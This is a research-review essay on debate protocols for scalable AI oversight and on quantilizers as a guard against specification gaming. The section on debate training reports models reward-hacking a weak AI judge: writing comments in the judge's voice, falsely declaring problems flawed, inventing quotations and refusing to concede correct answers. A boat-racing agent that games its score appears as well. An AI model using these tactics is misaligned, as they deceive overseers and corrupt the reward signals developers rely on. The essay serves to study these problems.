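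Barnes and Christiano say that Irving and others had raised this problem several years earlier, when they noted that good play might require more computing than the debaters could do. Someone who heard this in 2018 could reasonably have thought it would matter only in special cases such as cryptography. But in the trials, researchers observed that people arguing in ordinary language can often create the problem, and that the result is hard to tell from honest play. The evidence is informal. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws in these arguments, the reply was "not systematically".

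This changed the researchers' view of their own proposal. They had hoped debaters could show that an enormous argument was trustworthy by exploring small parts of it, but now called this hope overly optimistic. They thought that if debaters have limited computing power, debate can settle only questions in a class called MA, rather than PSPACE or NEXP. MA contains roughly the questions for which a debater can write out the whole proof and a checker can quickly verify it using random choices. Amplification has the same weakness, because a person may split a question into sub-questions that the model can't answer.

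Irving's later papers on debate start from the flaw, so debate's inventors agree about what the original rules can do when debaters have realistic limits. It was less clear how often the problem would come up in practice.

### Writing out the whole argument

One reader of *Debate update* suggested that both debaters write out their full arguments in advance, in language the judge can understand, and then quote from each other's. The reply was that this works only for arguments short enough to write down, though it is close to how people might run debates in practice.

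*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves theorems about a protocol of this kind. Alice writes out every step of her work, Bob names one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the work takes $T$ steps, each debater needs computation proportional to $T \log T$, and the number of human judgements doesn't grow with $T$. The honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, whereas in the 2018 version the honest debater needed unlimited power too.

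They extended this to questions on which people disagree. For example, Alice might review the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leave out one study because she predicts that three quarters of human raters would call its methods flawed. If Bob disputes her prediction, the developers ask raters about that study. Alice wins if the share who call its methods flawed is close enough to three quarters.

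The number of ratings doesn't grow with the length of the review, but it isn't small. It depends on $K$, which measures how much the final conclusion can change when the raters' probabilities change slightly. The protocol requires $192d^2\log 100$ samples, where $d$ is $150K$ rounded up. With $K = 1$, that is about 20 million ratings of one disputed step. Constants in proofs like this are often much larger than needed in practice, but the growth with $K^2$ is a more serious limit. If small errors of judgement can add up over a long argument, $K$ may be as large as the argument is long, and the savings disappear.

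The main drawback is that Alice has to write out her full argument. If she has made a large change to a piece of software, she must explain how and why every part of it works, in enough detail to answer any objection Bob could plausibly raise. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors asked whether a protocol could always give the honest debater an efficient strategy without requiring anyone to write all this out.

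### Estimating errors without finding them

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, went back to splitting arguments into parts, but gave Bob an easier job. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true, without having to identify which one is false. Alice then picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, and they repeat the process on that sub-claim. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's estimates. Alice earns points for correctly predicting the direction of Bob's errors, and earns more when the errors are bigger.

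Suppose Alice makes ten sub-claims, one of them false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 10 per cent chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the error among ten more sub-claims in the next round, he is off by about one point. Alice therefore can't benefit from a flaw she can't find herself. In the RSA-2048 debate, Bob could have told the judge how unsure he was about each range instead of having to guess.

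In general, by the theorem, for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has one whose probabilities she can't tell from the truth on average. Bob's strategy takes more computing than Alice's, by a limited factor that includes $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of sub-claims in each round. With ten sub-claims, $2^{3q}$ is about a billion, so the result is practical only if Alice splits her claims into very few parts at a time.

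Giving Bob this freedom creates a problem for an honest Alice, because Bob can cast a little doubt on each of her sub-claims and let the doubts add up. The protocol therefore needs her argument to be stable, which means that its conclusion doesn't hinge on small errors in the sub-claims. If each sub-claim has at most a chance $\epsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a chance $\rho\epsilon$ of being wrong, for some modest number $\rho$:

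$$\Pr[\text{conclusion wrong}] \le \rho\,\epsilon.$$

If all $q$ sub-claims must be true, as in most mathematical proofs, $\rho$ equals $q$. If the conclusion follows from a majority vote with two thirds in favour, $\rho$ is only 4, however many votes there are.

An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if she can find a stable argument whose sub-claims she knows how to answer. If her argument is unstable, the protocol rejects it even if it is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the protocol needs stable arguments to be useful but not to be safe, since Bob can still beat a false argument that is unstable. The reward for honesty is also small when debates are deep. With $\rho = 4$ and five levels of splitting, developers would need to run on the order of a thousand debates to get a useful training signal.

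An earlier preprint of this work had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability using the probability of one sub-claim given the others, when the proof needed the probability of each sub-claim on its own. Three other researchers, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found and fixed the mistake, and are co-authors of the July 2026 revision. An error like this is much easier to find and fix in a formal definition than in a general argument that debate will or won't work.

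### One random check, and a limit on every protocol

The same three researchers and Brown-Cohen then designed a simpler protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Alice again splits her claim into sub-claims, but she also says which of them are true. Bob can either show that her argument is too unstable, in which case she loses at once, or pick one sub-claim at random to examine further. He doesn't need to know whether any of them is false.

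Suppose Alice says that most published papers on a topic support some claim, and specifically that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, no more than half can really support it, so she must be lying about at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob picks one at random from the two thirds that she listed as supportive. His chance of finding a lie is at least

$$\frac{1/6}{2/3} = \frac{1}{4}.$$

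If Alice instead says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single lie is enough to turn a minority into a majority. Bob's chance of finding it with one random check may then be only 1 in 50. The protocol lets the developers limit $\rho$ in advance, and if they had set the limit at 4, Alice would lose for making an argument this delicate.

These chances multiply when an argument has several levels. If each claim about a paper also rests on a two-thirds majority, and so do the claims below that, a debate with three levels has at least a 1 in $4^3 = 64$ chance of catching a lie. About 190 debates would catch it 95 per cent of the time. With 99 sub-claims at each split, the whole tree would have 970,299 final claims to check.

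This protocol can handle the same problems as the 2025 one, but its guarantee applies to each question rather than to the average over many. Bob's best strategy also no longer depends on what Alice does, which should make training more stable.

Li and colleagues also proved a lower bound. Imagine that Bob is honest, that he and the judge work together, and that they can see Alice's whole tree of claims. To find out whether any final claim is true, they have to ask what human judgement says about it. If every split has a sensitivity of at least $\rho$ and there are $d$ levels, then to be right with probability $1 - \epsilon$ they need a number of questions $m$ of at least

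$$m \ge (1 - 2\epsilon)\,\rho^d.$$

The proof starts with a true claim and the questions the checkers would ask about it. If they ask too few, there is some set of final claims that they will probably not look at but that would overturn the conclusion if false. If those claims are false, the checkers will usually see the same answers as when they are true, and make the same decision. For three levels of 50-out-of-99 votes, being right 95 per cent of the time takes at least 112,500 questions. This count includes Bob's own predictions of what people would say, so it doesn't conflict with the 2023 protocol, where the judge checks one step but Bob may have to check them all.

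Barnes and Christiano suspected in 2020 that people could trust an argument only if checking it at random would find a flaw, either because the argument is small or because it would take many flaws to make it wrong. The lower bound proves much of this, and the new protocol carefully checks at random. Chen, Kalai and Xi's *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies protocols with a single AI system and no opponent, and Li and his co-authors note that one of its results relies on a special case of the same kind of stability.

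The bound assumes that human judgement is a black box, meaning that the only way to learn what people would say about a claim is to ask them. Some of the strongest results in complexity theory avoid limits like this by examining the program that does the judging. Li and his co-authors think it implausible that anyone could read the code of human judgement, but leave open whether a weaker assumption would allow better protocols.

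### How often real arguments are stable

When Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, introduced their protocol to other alignment researchers, Barnes responded in a comment. She was "really impressed by the technical work" and called it a big accomplishment to find a formal version of the problem in which people could prove meaningful things. But she didn't think it should be a substantial update about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split questions into parts. She thought the word "avoiding" in the paper's title was a bit misleading and expected the authors to change it. (The 2026 revision still has it, though the abstract says "mitigate" and the acknowledgements thank Barnes for her probing of the stability requirement.)

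Jacob Pfau, another researcher working on debate, asked why she saw so little reason to update. He suggested that she might already have known that obfuscation stops honest debaters from winning but doesn't necessarily let dishonest ones win. In that case, he thought, the paper should still change the minds of most people who had heard of the problem. Or she might think that Bob's strategy exists but would require too many resources to matter in practice.

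Barnes replied that she had always seen obfuscated arguments as a problem for honest debaters. Anyone can avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but the hard part is accepting the honest arguments that look the same. She didn't think the new protocol solved the examples in her original post. She seems right about the honest physics arguments, where an error in any one of dozens of parts could undermine the conclusion. The protocol would probably reject them along with the dishonest ones.

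She saw two reasons for hope. Obfuscated arguments might rarely come up in practice, or someone might find a protocol that uses the debaters' own sense of which sub-claims they can judge. For example, mathematicians can quickly tell whether a lemma about primality testing is sound, but not whether a given range contains a factor of RSA-2048. The 2026 lower bound doesn't rule out such a protocol, because it assumes Bob can learn about the final claims only by asking.

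Irving agreed with Barnes that the field needed more experiments. He thought later studies of scalable oversight had been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments, so researchers had not looked into the details. Barnes wanted experiments to use well-trained judges who engage deeply with the material, and to require very reliable answers rather than a statistically significant improvement over a baseline. Irving asked her and Pfau to discuss the design in detail.

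The 2025 paper offered an optimistic guess that important questions fall into two groups. Some, such as mathematical proofs, depend on every step being right, and a computer could check those. Others, like most of science, rest on a lot of noisy evidence, and their answers would be stable. A commenter gave the counterexample of whether the largest human is male. This is a question about ordinary facts, but if men and women were about equally large on average, a tiny change in either average could reverse the answer.

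Another commenter asked what happens if judges are predictably biased, for instance by always finding claims with a negative tone less likely. Alice could then word her sub-claims to exploit this. Irving called this a big issue. Debate only speeds up a huge calculation made of human judgements, and if people's errors make the result wrong, good debating may not correct it. As an example, he said that many organisations plan to use such methods to check AI-generated safety research, and that people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

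Barnes accepted that the protocol was an achievement, and Brown-Cohen and Irving accepted that they hadn't shown that most questions have stable arguments. The disagreement was now an empirical one about real arguments, which further theorems about debate can't resolve. Pfau added that language models already seem to apply what they learn from checkable tasks to questions that are harder to check, so the value of debate depends on how much reliability it adds and what resources it requires.

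He also proposed a way to look for stable arguments. The debaters would see a proof from a textbook, and the judge, who can't see it, would decide whether it uses a particular theorem. A dishonest debater could present a different but correct proof, so the honest one would have to argue about which approach a textbook would naturally take. Pfau wasn't sure what independent evidence about a textbook's likely approach would look like.

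## Debate measured with human and AI judges

Since 2018, researchers have run debates to find out how often real arguments are stable and how well a real judge follows them, which theorems can't show. The first experiments used a toy judge that looked at pixels, and more recent ones have used hundreds of people and AI models trained to win. The experiments have become far more realistic, but they mostly leave out the kind of argument that worries Barnes.

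### Guessing a digit from six pixels

Irving and colleagues ran one small machine experiment for their 2018 proposal. Two debaters saw a picture of a handwritten digit, which the judge, a simple neural network, could not see. One debater named the correct digit and the other named a wrong one. They took turns revealing one pixel at a time until the judge had four or six, and the judge picked whichever of the two digits fitted those pixels better.

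The judge named the right digit 59.4 per cent of the time when given six random pixels and no debate. When debaters chose the six pixels, the honest debater won 88.9 per cent of the time. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2 and 85.2 per cent.

This comparison favours debate, because the judge had to choose among all ten digits without it and between only two with it. In a harder version, the liar didn't have to name a digit and won whenever the judge's best guess out of ten was wrong. The honest side then won 74.4 per cent of games with six pixels and 59.7 per cent with four. Those are improvements of 15 and 11.5 percentage points over judging without debate, compared with 29.5 and 37 when the liar had to name a digit. Some of the difference is a real benefit of making the liar commit to one digit, but the experiment can't separate that from the benefit of giving the judge fewer digits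 to choose from.

Details of the rules also affected who won. In the harder version with four pixels, the honest player won 68.4 per cent of games when moving second and 51.0 per cent when moving first. Players could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, so an honest player could not disprove a claim that the digit was an 8 by pointing to a gap where an 8 would have a line. Successful lies were mostly about 8s and 9s.

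Irving and his co-authors acknowledged replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". Their debaters saw the whole picture and could not lie about a pixel. The later dispute was about honest debaters who can't find the decisive fact themselves, and a game of six pixels can't contain an error that neither player can find. A sceptic could therefore accept the result without changing their mind.

### Stories the judge can't read

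The next experiments used language, but in many of them the source of information was still hidden from the judge. In the design that Julian Michael describes in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the debaters have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and the judge has not, but the debaters can show the judge certified quotes from it. Researchers compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that has a 50 per cent chance of being wrong.

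*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the early results. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer hard reading questions. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy when only the debaters had the text. Akbir Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate in this setting. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported a similar benefit from training the debaters. But Zachary Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that debate without hidden text did not consistently beat asking the judge directly.

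The hidden text explains much of this pattern. A judge who hasn't read the story learns something from every quote, even if the debate doesn't improve the judge's reasoning. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that the advantage shrinks when the judge can see the passage, which suggests that some of the gains came from retrieving evidence rather than checking it better. Hidden text also makes the honest debater's job easy, because it contains the decisive sentence.

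Consultancy can also be a weak baseline. If the adviser has to defend the wrong answer half the time, a judge who always believes the adviser will be right half the time, and debate may look good mainly because consultancy does so badly. Elasky and his co-authors avoid this by letting the adviser argue for its own answer.

The order of speeches can affect the outcome, as it did with the pixels. Carro, Mester and colleagues found in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) that when debaters took turns, the second speaker had a significant advantage with an AI judge. Models were also more persuasive when they defended positions they already held, which is some support for the claim that lying is harder. But in side-by-side comparisons, an AI evaluator rated their arguments for the opposite position as higher quality.

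### People and AI models as judges

The 2026 study by Carro and colleagues is the best recent evidence about human judges. They collected 507 human judgments across five conditions, and each participant took part in only one session. The debates covered ten subjects that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules. One debate was about whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them and then gave up. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, who each had three turns of up to 100 words. Neither debater had any hidden text.

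Among people who read a debate about the claim they were judging, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Those percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 afterwards. Among people who had a single adviser instead, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change that could easily be due to chance.

The improvement is statistically significant, but it is weaker evidence for debate than it appears to be. The debate group happened to start about ten points below the consultancy group, and below chance, so it had more room to improve. The two groups' final scores are close enough that chance could explain the difference, and a judge who is right 58 per cent of the time is still a poor supervisor. A second group, who read debates before discussing them with others, also improved, from 52.0 to 63.0 per cent, but this gain was not significant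 after correction for multiple tests.

Confidence helped predict accuracy. Across these two groups, people who were at least 75 per cent confident after the debate were right 74 per cent of the time. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Discussing the question for a few minutes did not improve accuracy.

AI judges saw the same debates with much less consistent results.

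| AI judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. Most of the models had probably learned the facts in training, so they could gain little from a debate and might switch from a right answer to a wrong one. Carro and her co-authors suggest that debate may work best when the debaters are moderately more capable than the judge. Gemma, a small model, may be too weak to evaluate the arguments, and Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close to the debaters in ability. They call this explanation tentative, and it doesn't fit the human results well, because the gap in ability between people and the debaters was presumably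 the largest.

They also put several AI judges on a panel, each prompted to start with either a true or a false view of the subject. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent. In panels of copies that didn't have to agree, a judge who alone held the right view abandoned it 25.8 per cent of the time, while a judge who alone held the wrong view switched to the right one 17.7 per cent of the time. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent in panels of seven judges drawn from a mix of five models. Copies of one model are therefore a bad choice for a panel of AI judges.

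### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues tested AI judges on 976 programming problems and 120 abstract visual puzzles, whose answers could not be looked up. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed and gave reasons, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The judge could see the whole problem and the solution. Accuracy on correct and incorrect solutions counted equally, so a judge could not score well by approving everything.

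Adding a critic improved the judge's score in three of five pairings of debaters and judge, by 14 to 16 points in the main analysis. A simpler prompt cut one of these gains to about 7 points. The critic made no clear difference in the other two pairings. The judges that improved did so mostly by approving fewer wrong solutions. Approving wrong solutions is the more important error to fix when verdicts serve as rewards, because it teaches a model to produce more of them.

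In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge stopped checking. Without a critic, one small judge, gpt-oss-20B, worked through the problem itself in 67 to 82 per cent of its correct verdicts. With a critic, this fell to between 16 and 31 per cent, as the judge summarised the critic's opinion instead of testing it.

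After adding maths problems, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal put the condition differently in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (June 2026), writing that debate helps when the judge is above a certain threshold of ability. The two versions fit the same few pairings but have different implications for very capable AI. If debate's usefulness depends on the critic's lead over the judge, stronger AI should make debate more useful. If it depends on the judge's own ability, better critics won't help a judge below the threshold, and people can't make themselves smarter to keep up.

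Rebuttals made no measurable difference. Full debates and debates that stopped after the opening statements led to the same verdict 94 to 99 per cent of the time. This helps anyone who wants a quick check, but the experiment supports one-round criticism more than it supports debate. The 2018 theorem relies on many turns, each narrowing the dispute, whereas on these tasks the judges' entire gain came from the first turn.

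### Models that train to win

These experiments mostly used existing models without further training, whereas the original proposal was to train models by having them debate. Training gives the debaters thousands of chances to learn what convinces a particular judge, including tricks unrelated to the truth.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on competition mathematics at Google DeepMind. A weaker AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, determined the reward and did not change during training. In the ordinary version, the model (Alice) wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was right. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic (Bob), who attacked Alice's solution before the judge decided. If six of eight votes went to Alice, she received 0.75 and Bob 0.25. The researchers knew the correct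 answers but used them only to evaluate the training.

Without Bob, Alice soon learned to fool the judge. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, which researchers call reward hacking. She declared problems flawed and wrote comments in the judge's voice, as though the judge had already approved her work. When training was 30 per cent complete, she was doing this in about 90 per cent of her solutions. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

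With Bob, the judge remained reliable for much longer, and Alice's accuracy levelled off instead of falling. Alice's best accuracy on new problems was 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without Bob and 77.3 per cent when Alice trained on the real answers. Debate therefore recovered about 45 per cent of the accuracy lost by training with the weak judge. The two-point gain is small, but preventing the collapse matters more, because on a task with no answer key, developers couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

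But this worked only because the researchers limited Bob's critiques to 150 words or fewer. In early trials without a limit, his critiques grew longer and longer, and he won almost every time. By the end of training, Bob still rarely admitted that a solution was right, even when instructed to, because he received more reward for objecting. Against a weaker version of the judge, he invented quotations. Letting Alice reply helped in that case, though she began writing in capital letters and making accusations.

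In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post about the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton defend letting Bob lie. Developers would keep only Alice's first answer and discard the rest, so Bob can argue like a lawyer, making the strongest case whatever the facts. Brown-Cohen and Kenton still call Bob's exploitation of the judge one of the main drawbacks. A word limit that stops Bob from shouting may also stop him from explaining a subtle mistake.

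Kenton and colleagues compare their work with that of Wells and colleagues, who got a less encouraging result from a similar game on easier maths problems. The proposer's accuracy rose and, with a weak judge, exceeded that of a proposer trained without a critic. But the judge rejected correct solutions increasingly often, because the critic had learned to condemn everything in strong language. In longer debates, the critic agreed with the proposer at first, then attacked the solution in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. These results came from one training run of each kind.

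Kenton and his co-authors think the results differ partly because the other team's model could already solve most of its problems, so the team cut the model's reasoning short. The word limit may matter just as much, because the other critic could write up to 768 tokens a turn (roughly 500 words), over three times Kenton's limit. On this reading, the two experiments largely agree that a critic trained against a fixed judge learns to exploit it unless someone stops it.

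Researchers disagree more about whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training by sampling 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then favouring whichever did best with the judge. Adding a critic reduced exploitation of the judge in two of three domains, but favouring the strongest critiques made no measurable difference. Kenton's team found in early trials that an untrained critic was no better than none, and concluded that the two debaters have to train together. Neither result is strong. Arcadia's main analysis used only 28 questions, and picking the best of 50 samples puts much less pressure on a judge than training does. The question is central to the 2018 proposal, which expects honesty to come from competition between two debaters that are both learning.

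### What would test the disputed point

The experiments have narrowed the disagreement about when a critic helps. Most researchers who run them now report that gains depend on what the critic can add and on whether the judge can resist persuasion. The experiments have also shifted part of the dispute to who should judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect AI judges to provide the rewards, because people can't keep up with tasks that run to millions of tokens. Carro and colleagues think debate is promising for human judges but warn against assuming that it will work for AI judges.

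The experiments have had no visible effect on the disagreement over obfuscated arguments. Barnes and Irving complain that follow-up studies are too weak to detect the problem, and their complaint is partly about sample size. Showing a statistically significant improvement over a baseline takes many debates, so each has to be quick and shallow. For example, reliably detecting an improvement from 50 to 58 per cent takes around 600 judgments in each group. If the goal is instead to show that judges are right at least 95 per cent of the time, 59 debates without a mistake are enough for 95 per cent confidence, and researchers can spend a day on each.

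The 2026 studies have the same weakness. A critique of 150 words can't contain an argument with a thousand parts, and the claims in Carro's study were simple facts. Elasky and his co-authors say that the concern about obfuscated arguments does not directly apply to their protocol. Guan and Hou, in *When Debate Fails*, came closer by training language models to play the prover–estimator game itself, but they too chose tasks with checkable answers, which were difficult because the texts were long.

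A test that could change Barnes's mind would need questions like her team's physics puzzles, which have known answers but allow obfuscated arguments. The dishonest side would need time and a strong incentive to build long arguments, since a model that has never had to hide an error in one may not try to. Judges would need training and hours to work through the arguments, and neither side could have a hidden text to quote from.

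The researchers would also have to report what share of correct but complicated arguments the judge accepts while still rejecting nearly all the false ones, since a judge who rejects everything suspicious would catch every lie and still fail Barnes's test. Barnes and Irving could each write down beforehand the share they expect the judge to accept.

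## Quantilizers: a proof that shows exactly what must be assumed

Models in the debate experiments learned to exploit a fixed judge, and an AI system that maximises any imperfect measure may likewise exploit the places where the measure differs from what its developers want. A quantilizer limits the damage without improving the measure, by picking at random from the top-scoring fraction of a trusted set of actions instead of taking the highest-scoring action. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, proposed the design in a 2016 workshop paper, which MIRI had announced the previous November in *New paper* (2015).

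### Why maximising finds the errors in a measure

An AI trained on a boat-racing game learned to circle in a small lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same targets while losing every race. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) notes that circling scored only about 20 per cent more than winning. The score was a reasonable guide to most ways of playing, but it badly overrated the one the AI settled on.

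Taylor et al. (2016) quote a more general warning from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. If a system's objective depends on only some of the variables it controls, the system will often set the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those. MIRI's example is an AI that is told to make money on the stock market and has no reason to avoid causing a crash.

Suppose an AI can choose among a million plans, and its measure of how good they are is right about all but one, a disaster that it ranks first. Picking a plan at random carries a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, but a maximiser, which picks the top-ranked plan, is certain to cause it. Testing the measure on a thousand random plans would almost certainly miss the error.

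### The rule and the bound

A quantilizer needs a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action if a trusted source, such as a person doing the same job, were choosing.

```
Quantilize(base, score, q):
    rank the actions from highest score to lowest
    keep the top actions whose base probabilities add up to q
    pick one of these at random, in proportion to its base probability
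```

(If the last action would take the total above q, the rule counts only part of its probability.) With q = 1, the quantilizer samples from the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it comes closer to maximising the score, but only over actions the base distribution could produce.

The proof is short. Write $\gamma(a)$ for the base probability of an action $a$, and $Q(a)$ for the probability that the quantilizer picks it. The actions it keeps have a total base probability of q, so to make their new probabilities add up to 1, the rule divides each by q. The other actions get zero. For every action, then,

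$$Q(a) \le \frac{\gamma(a)}{q}.$$

Now let $c(a)$ be any harm the action might do, measured as a number that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by $c(a)$ and adding up over all actions gives

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a).$$

A quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the trusted source it samples from. If a disaster has a one-in-a-million chance under that source and q is 0.01, the quantilizer's chance of causing it is at most one in 10,000. In the example with a million plans, it keeps the top 10,000, one of which is the disaster. The proof uses no facts about the harm, so developers don't need to know what might go wrong or why the score overrates it.

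Taylor also proved that no other rule with this guarantee achieves a higher expected score. If a rule made some action more than 1/q times as likely as the base distribution does, the guarantee would fail for a harm that comes only from that action. Every rule with the guarantee must therefore obey this cap on each action's probability, and a rule gets the highest expected score under the cap by giving the best actions their maximum probability first.

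Quantilizers improved on satisficing, an older idea in which an AI looks for any action that is good enough. The standard objection to satisficing was that the AI could build a maximiser to do the work, since that is also good enough. MIRI answered that if handing the job to a maximiser is bizarre under the base distribution, it will remain rare for a quantilizer. That was a good answer in 2015, but people now hand work to AI systems all the time, so a base distribution copied from human behaviour would include doing so.

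### What has to be true of the base distribution

The bound limits the quantilizer's risk only relative to its base distribution, so it guarantees safety only if that distribution is safe enough. If actions drawn from the trusted distribution cause some accident once in a thousand tries, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may cause it as often as once in ten.

The best fraction also has to contain useful plans. Suppose one in a billion of the plans a person might come up with would cure a disease. A quantilizer then needs a q of about one billionth to have a good chance of finding a cure. With that q, the guarantee allows a one-in-a-million disaster to become certain.

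The distribution has no obvious source. If developers train a model to predict people, a very good model may predict one action with near certainty, which leaves the quantilizer almost nothing to choose from. A worse model's predictions vary more, but some of that variation comes from its mistakes. One suggestion is to ask what the person would have done if small details had been different, such as the order of the options on a list. *Recursive Quantilizers II* proposes asking the AI system for a safe distribution to quantilize on, along with a way to judge the results. The system can then improve the choice of distribution, but the developers need a reason to trust its answer.

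Repeated choices weaken the bound much faster than a small q does. If a quantilizer makes T choices in a row, a particular sequence of actions can become up to

$$\left(\frac{1}{q}\right)^{T}$$

times as likely as under the base distribution. With q = 0.1 and only six choices, this factor is a million, enough to turn a one-in-a-million sequence into a certainty.

Whether that matters depends on how harm arises. If each action does its own harm and the harms add up, the total is still at most 1/q times the base level, however many choices there are. The danger comes from actions that are harmless individually but harmful together. For example, suppose an AI decides every minute whether to buy or sell one share. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the resulting file as a program. Each trade is ordinary, since buying and selling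 are equally likely under the base distribution, but the right series of trades could encode any program, including a dangerous AI.

Developers could avoid this by quantilizing over whole plans, which keeps the factor at 1/q for the entire sequence. But the AI then gains much less from each choice. For example, to keep the total factor at 10 over six separate choices, it would have to draw from the top 68 per cent each time.

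In its announcement, MIRI listed repeated choices and dependence on the base distribution among the limits Taylor had found. It added that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value, which can happen if small actions have large effects much later. The harms and benefits of people's actions might roughly cancel out, but the theorem limits only how much the harms grow, so a quantilizer could lose the benefits that balanced them.

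### When imitation or maximising is safer

Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, turned this last problem into a set of conditions. He divided the value of an action into an explicit part, which the AI can measure, and a hidden part, which it can't. He assumed that the people who demonstrate the task lose at most k from the hidden part on average, since people who forget to mention a danger usually still avoid it. Then he asked which strategy has the best guaranteed performance.

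| Hidden part of the value | Strategy with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Can be extremely bad, but good only up to a limit | Quantilizing |
| Can be extremely good, but bad only up to a limit | Maximising or imitating |
| Can be extremely good or extremely bad | Imitating |

Taylor's theorem covers the case in which the hidden part is never positive. The quantilizer's guaranteed value is then its explicit score minus k/q. This guarantee disappears when the hidden part can be positive. Suppose half of a person's actions have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other half a hidden harm of 1,000, so the person loses nothing on average. If the explicit score favours the harmful half, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 loses 1,000 every time. The expected harm has only doubled, from 500 to 1,000, which is within Taylor's bound, but the benefits that offset it are gone.

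Carey also tried the method on three simple control tasks and games, using recordings of people's play as the base distribution. Quantilizers did better in all three than agents trained to maximise the explicit reward, because the maximisers gamed it. One quantilizer, with q = 0.01, did substantially better than plain imitation at making a simulated one-legged robot hop, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks.

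One of those two was a pinball game, the only task in which the theorem gave a guarantee. This result doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem applies to an exact quantilizer and these were neural networks trained on a limited number of recordings. There were only 380 pinball games, so the top 1 per cent was about four games. But anyone deciding whether to use the method would need to compare it with imitation, and the experiments gave little reason to prefer quantilizing.

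In a related post, *When to use quantilization*, Carey listed the conditions a real task would have to meet. Doing better than a person by a modest factor must be enough. People must express everything important either in the explicit goal or in their demonstrations, and the AI must not make unseen benefits rarer. The score must also rise steeply enough to justify the risk of departing from imitation. He thought it would be nice if some pivotal task met these conditions, but "the jury is still out" on whether any does.

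### Faulty rewards and careless base distributions

Everitt and colleagues applied the idea to an AI that learns from rewards, some of which are wrong. Their simplest agent wanders until it has visited every state of its environment. It then picks one at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold, and stays there. If a share s of the states have faulty rewards, the best threshold keeps the agent's average loss, on a scale from 0 to 1, to at most

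$$1 - (1 - \sqrt{s})^2.$$

With one faulty state in a thousand, this is about 0.06. Under the same conditions, an agent that maximises its observed reward can lose nearly everything.

The conditions are demanding. The agent must be able to stay wherever it likes and never get trapped, and high rewards must be common. The first two conditions make it safe to try everything once, which an AI can't do safely if some mistakes are irreversible. Everitt and colleagues defined another version for environments where the agent can't stay put, but its guarantee is often much weaker. They call this version "unsuitable for practical implementation" because it has to evaluate every possible policy.

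The experiment used a grid of 25 tiles, one of which reported the maximum reward but was worth nothing. A standard learning agent found that tile and stayed there, earning a true reward of about 0.01. When there were four good tiles, each worth 0.9, quantilizing agents earned between 0.67 and 0.77 on average. With only one good tile, they earned 0.38 at the lowest threshold and 0.05 at the highest, though choosing equally often between the good tile and the faulty one would have averaged 0.45. Quantilizing helps when good options greatly outnumber deceptive ones, but developers can't use the method to find out whether they do.

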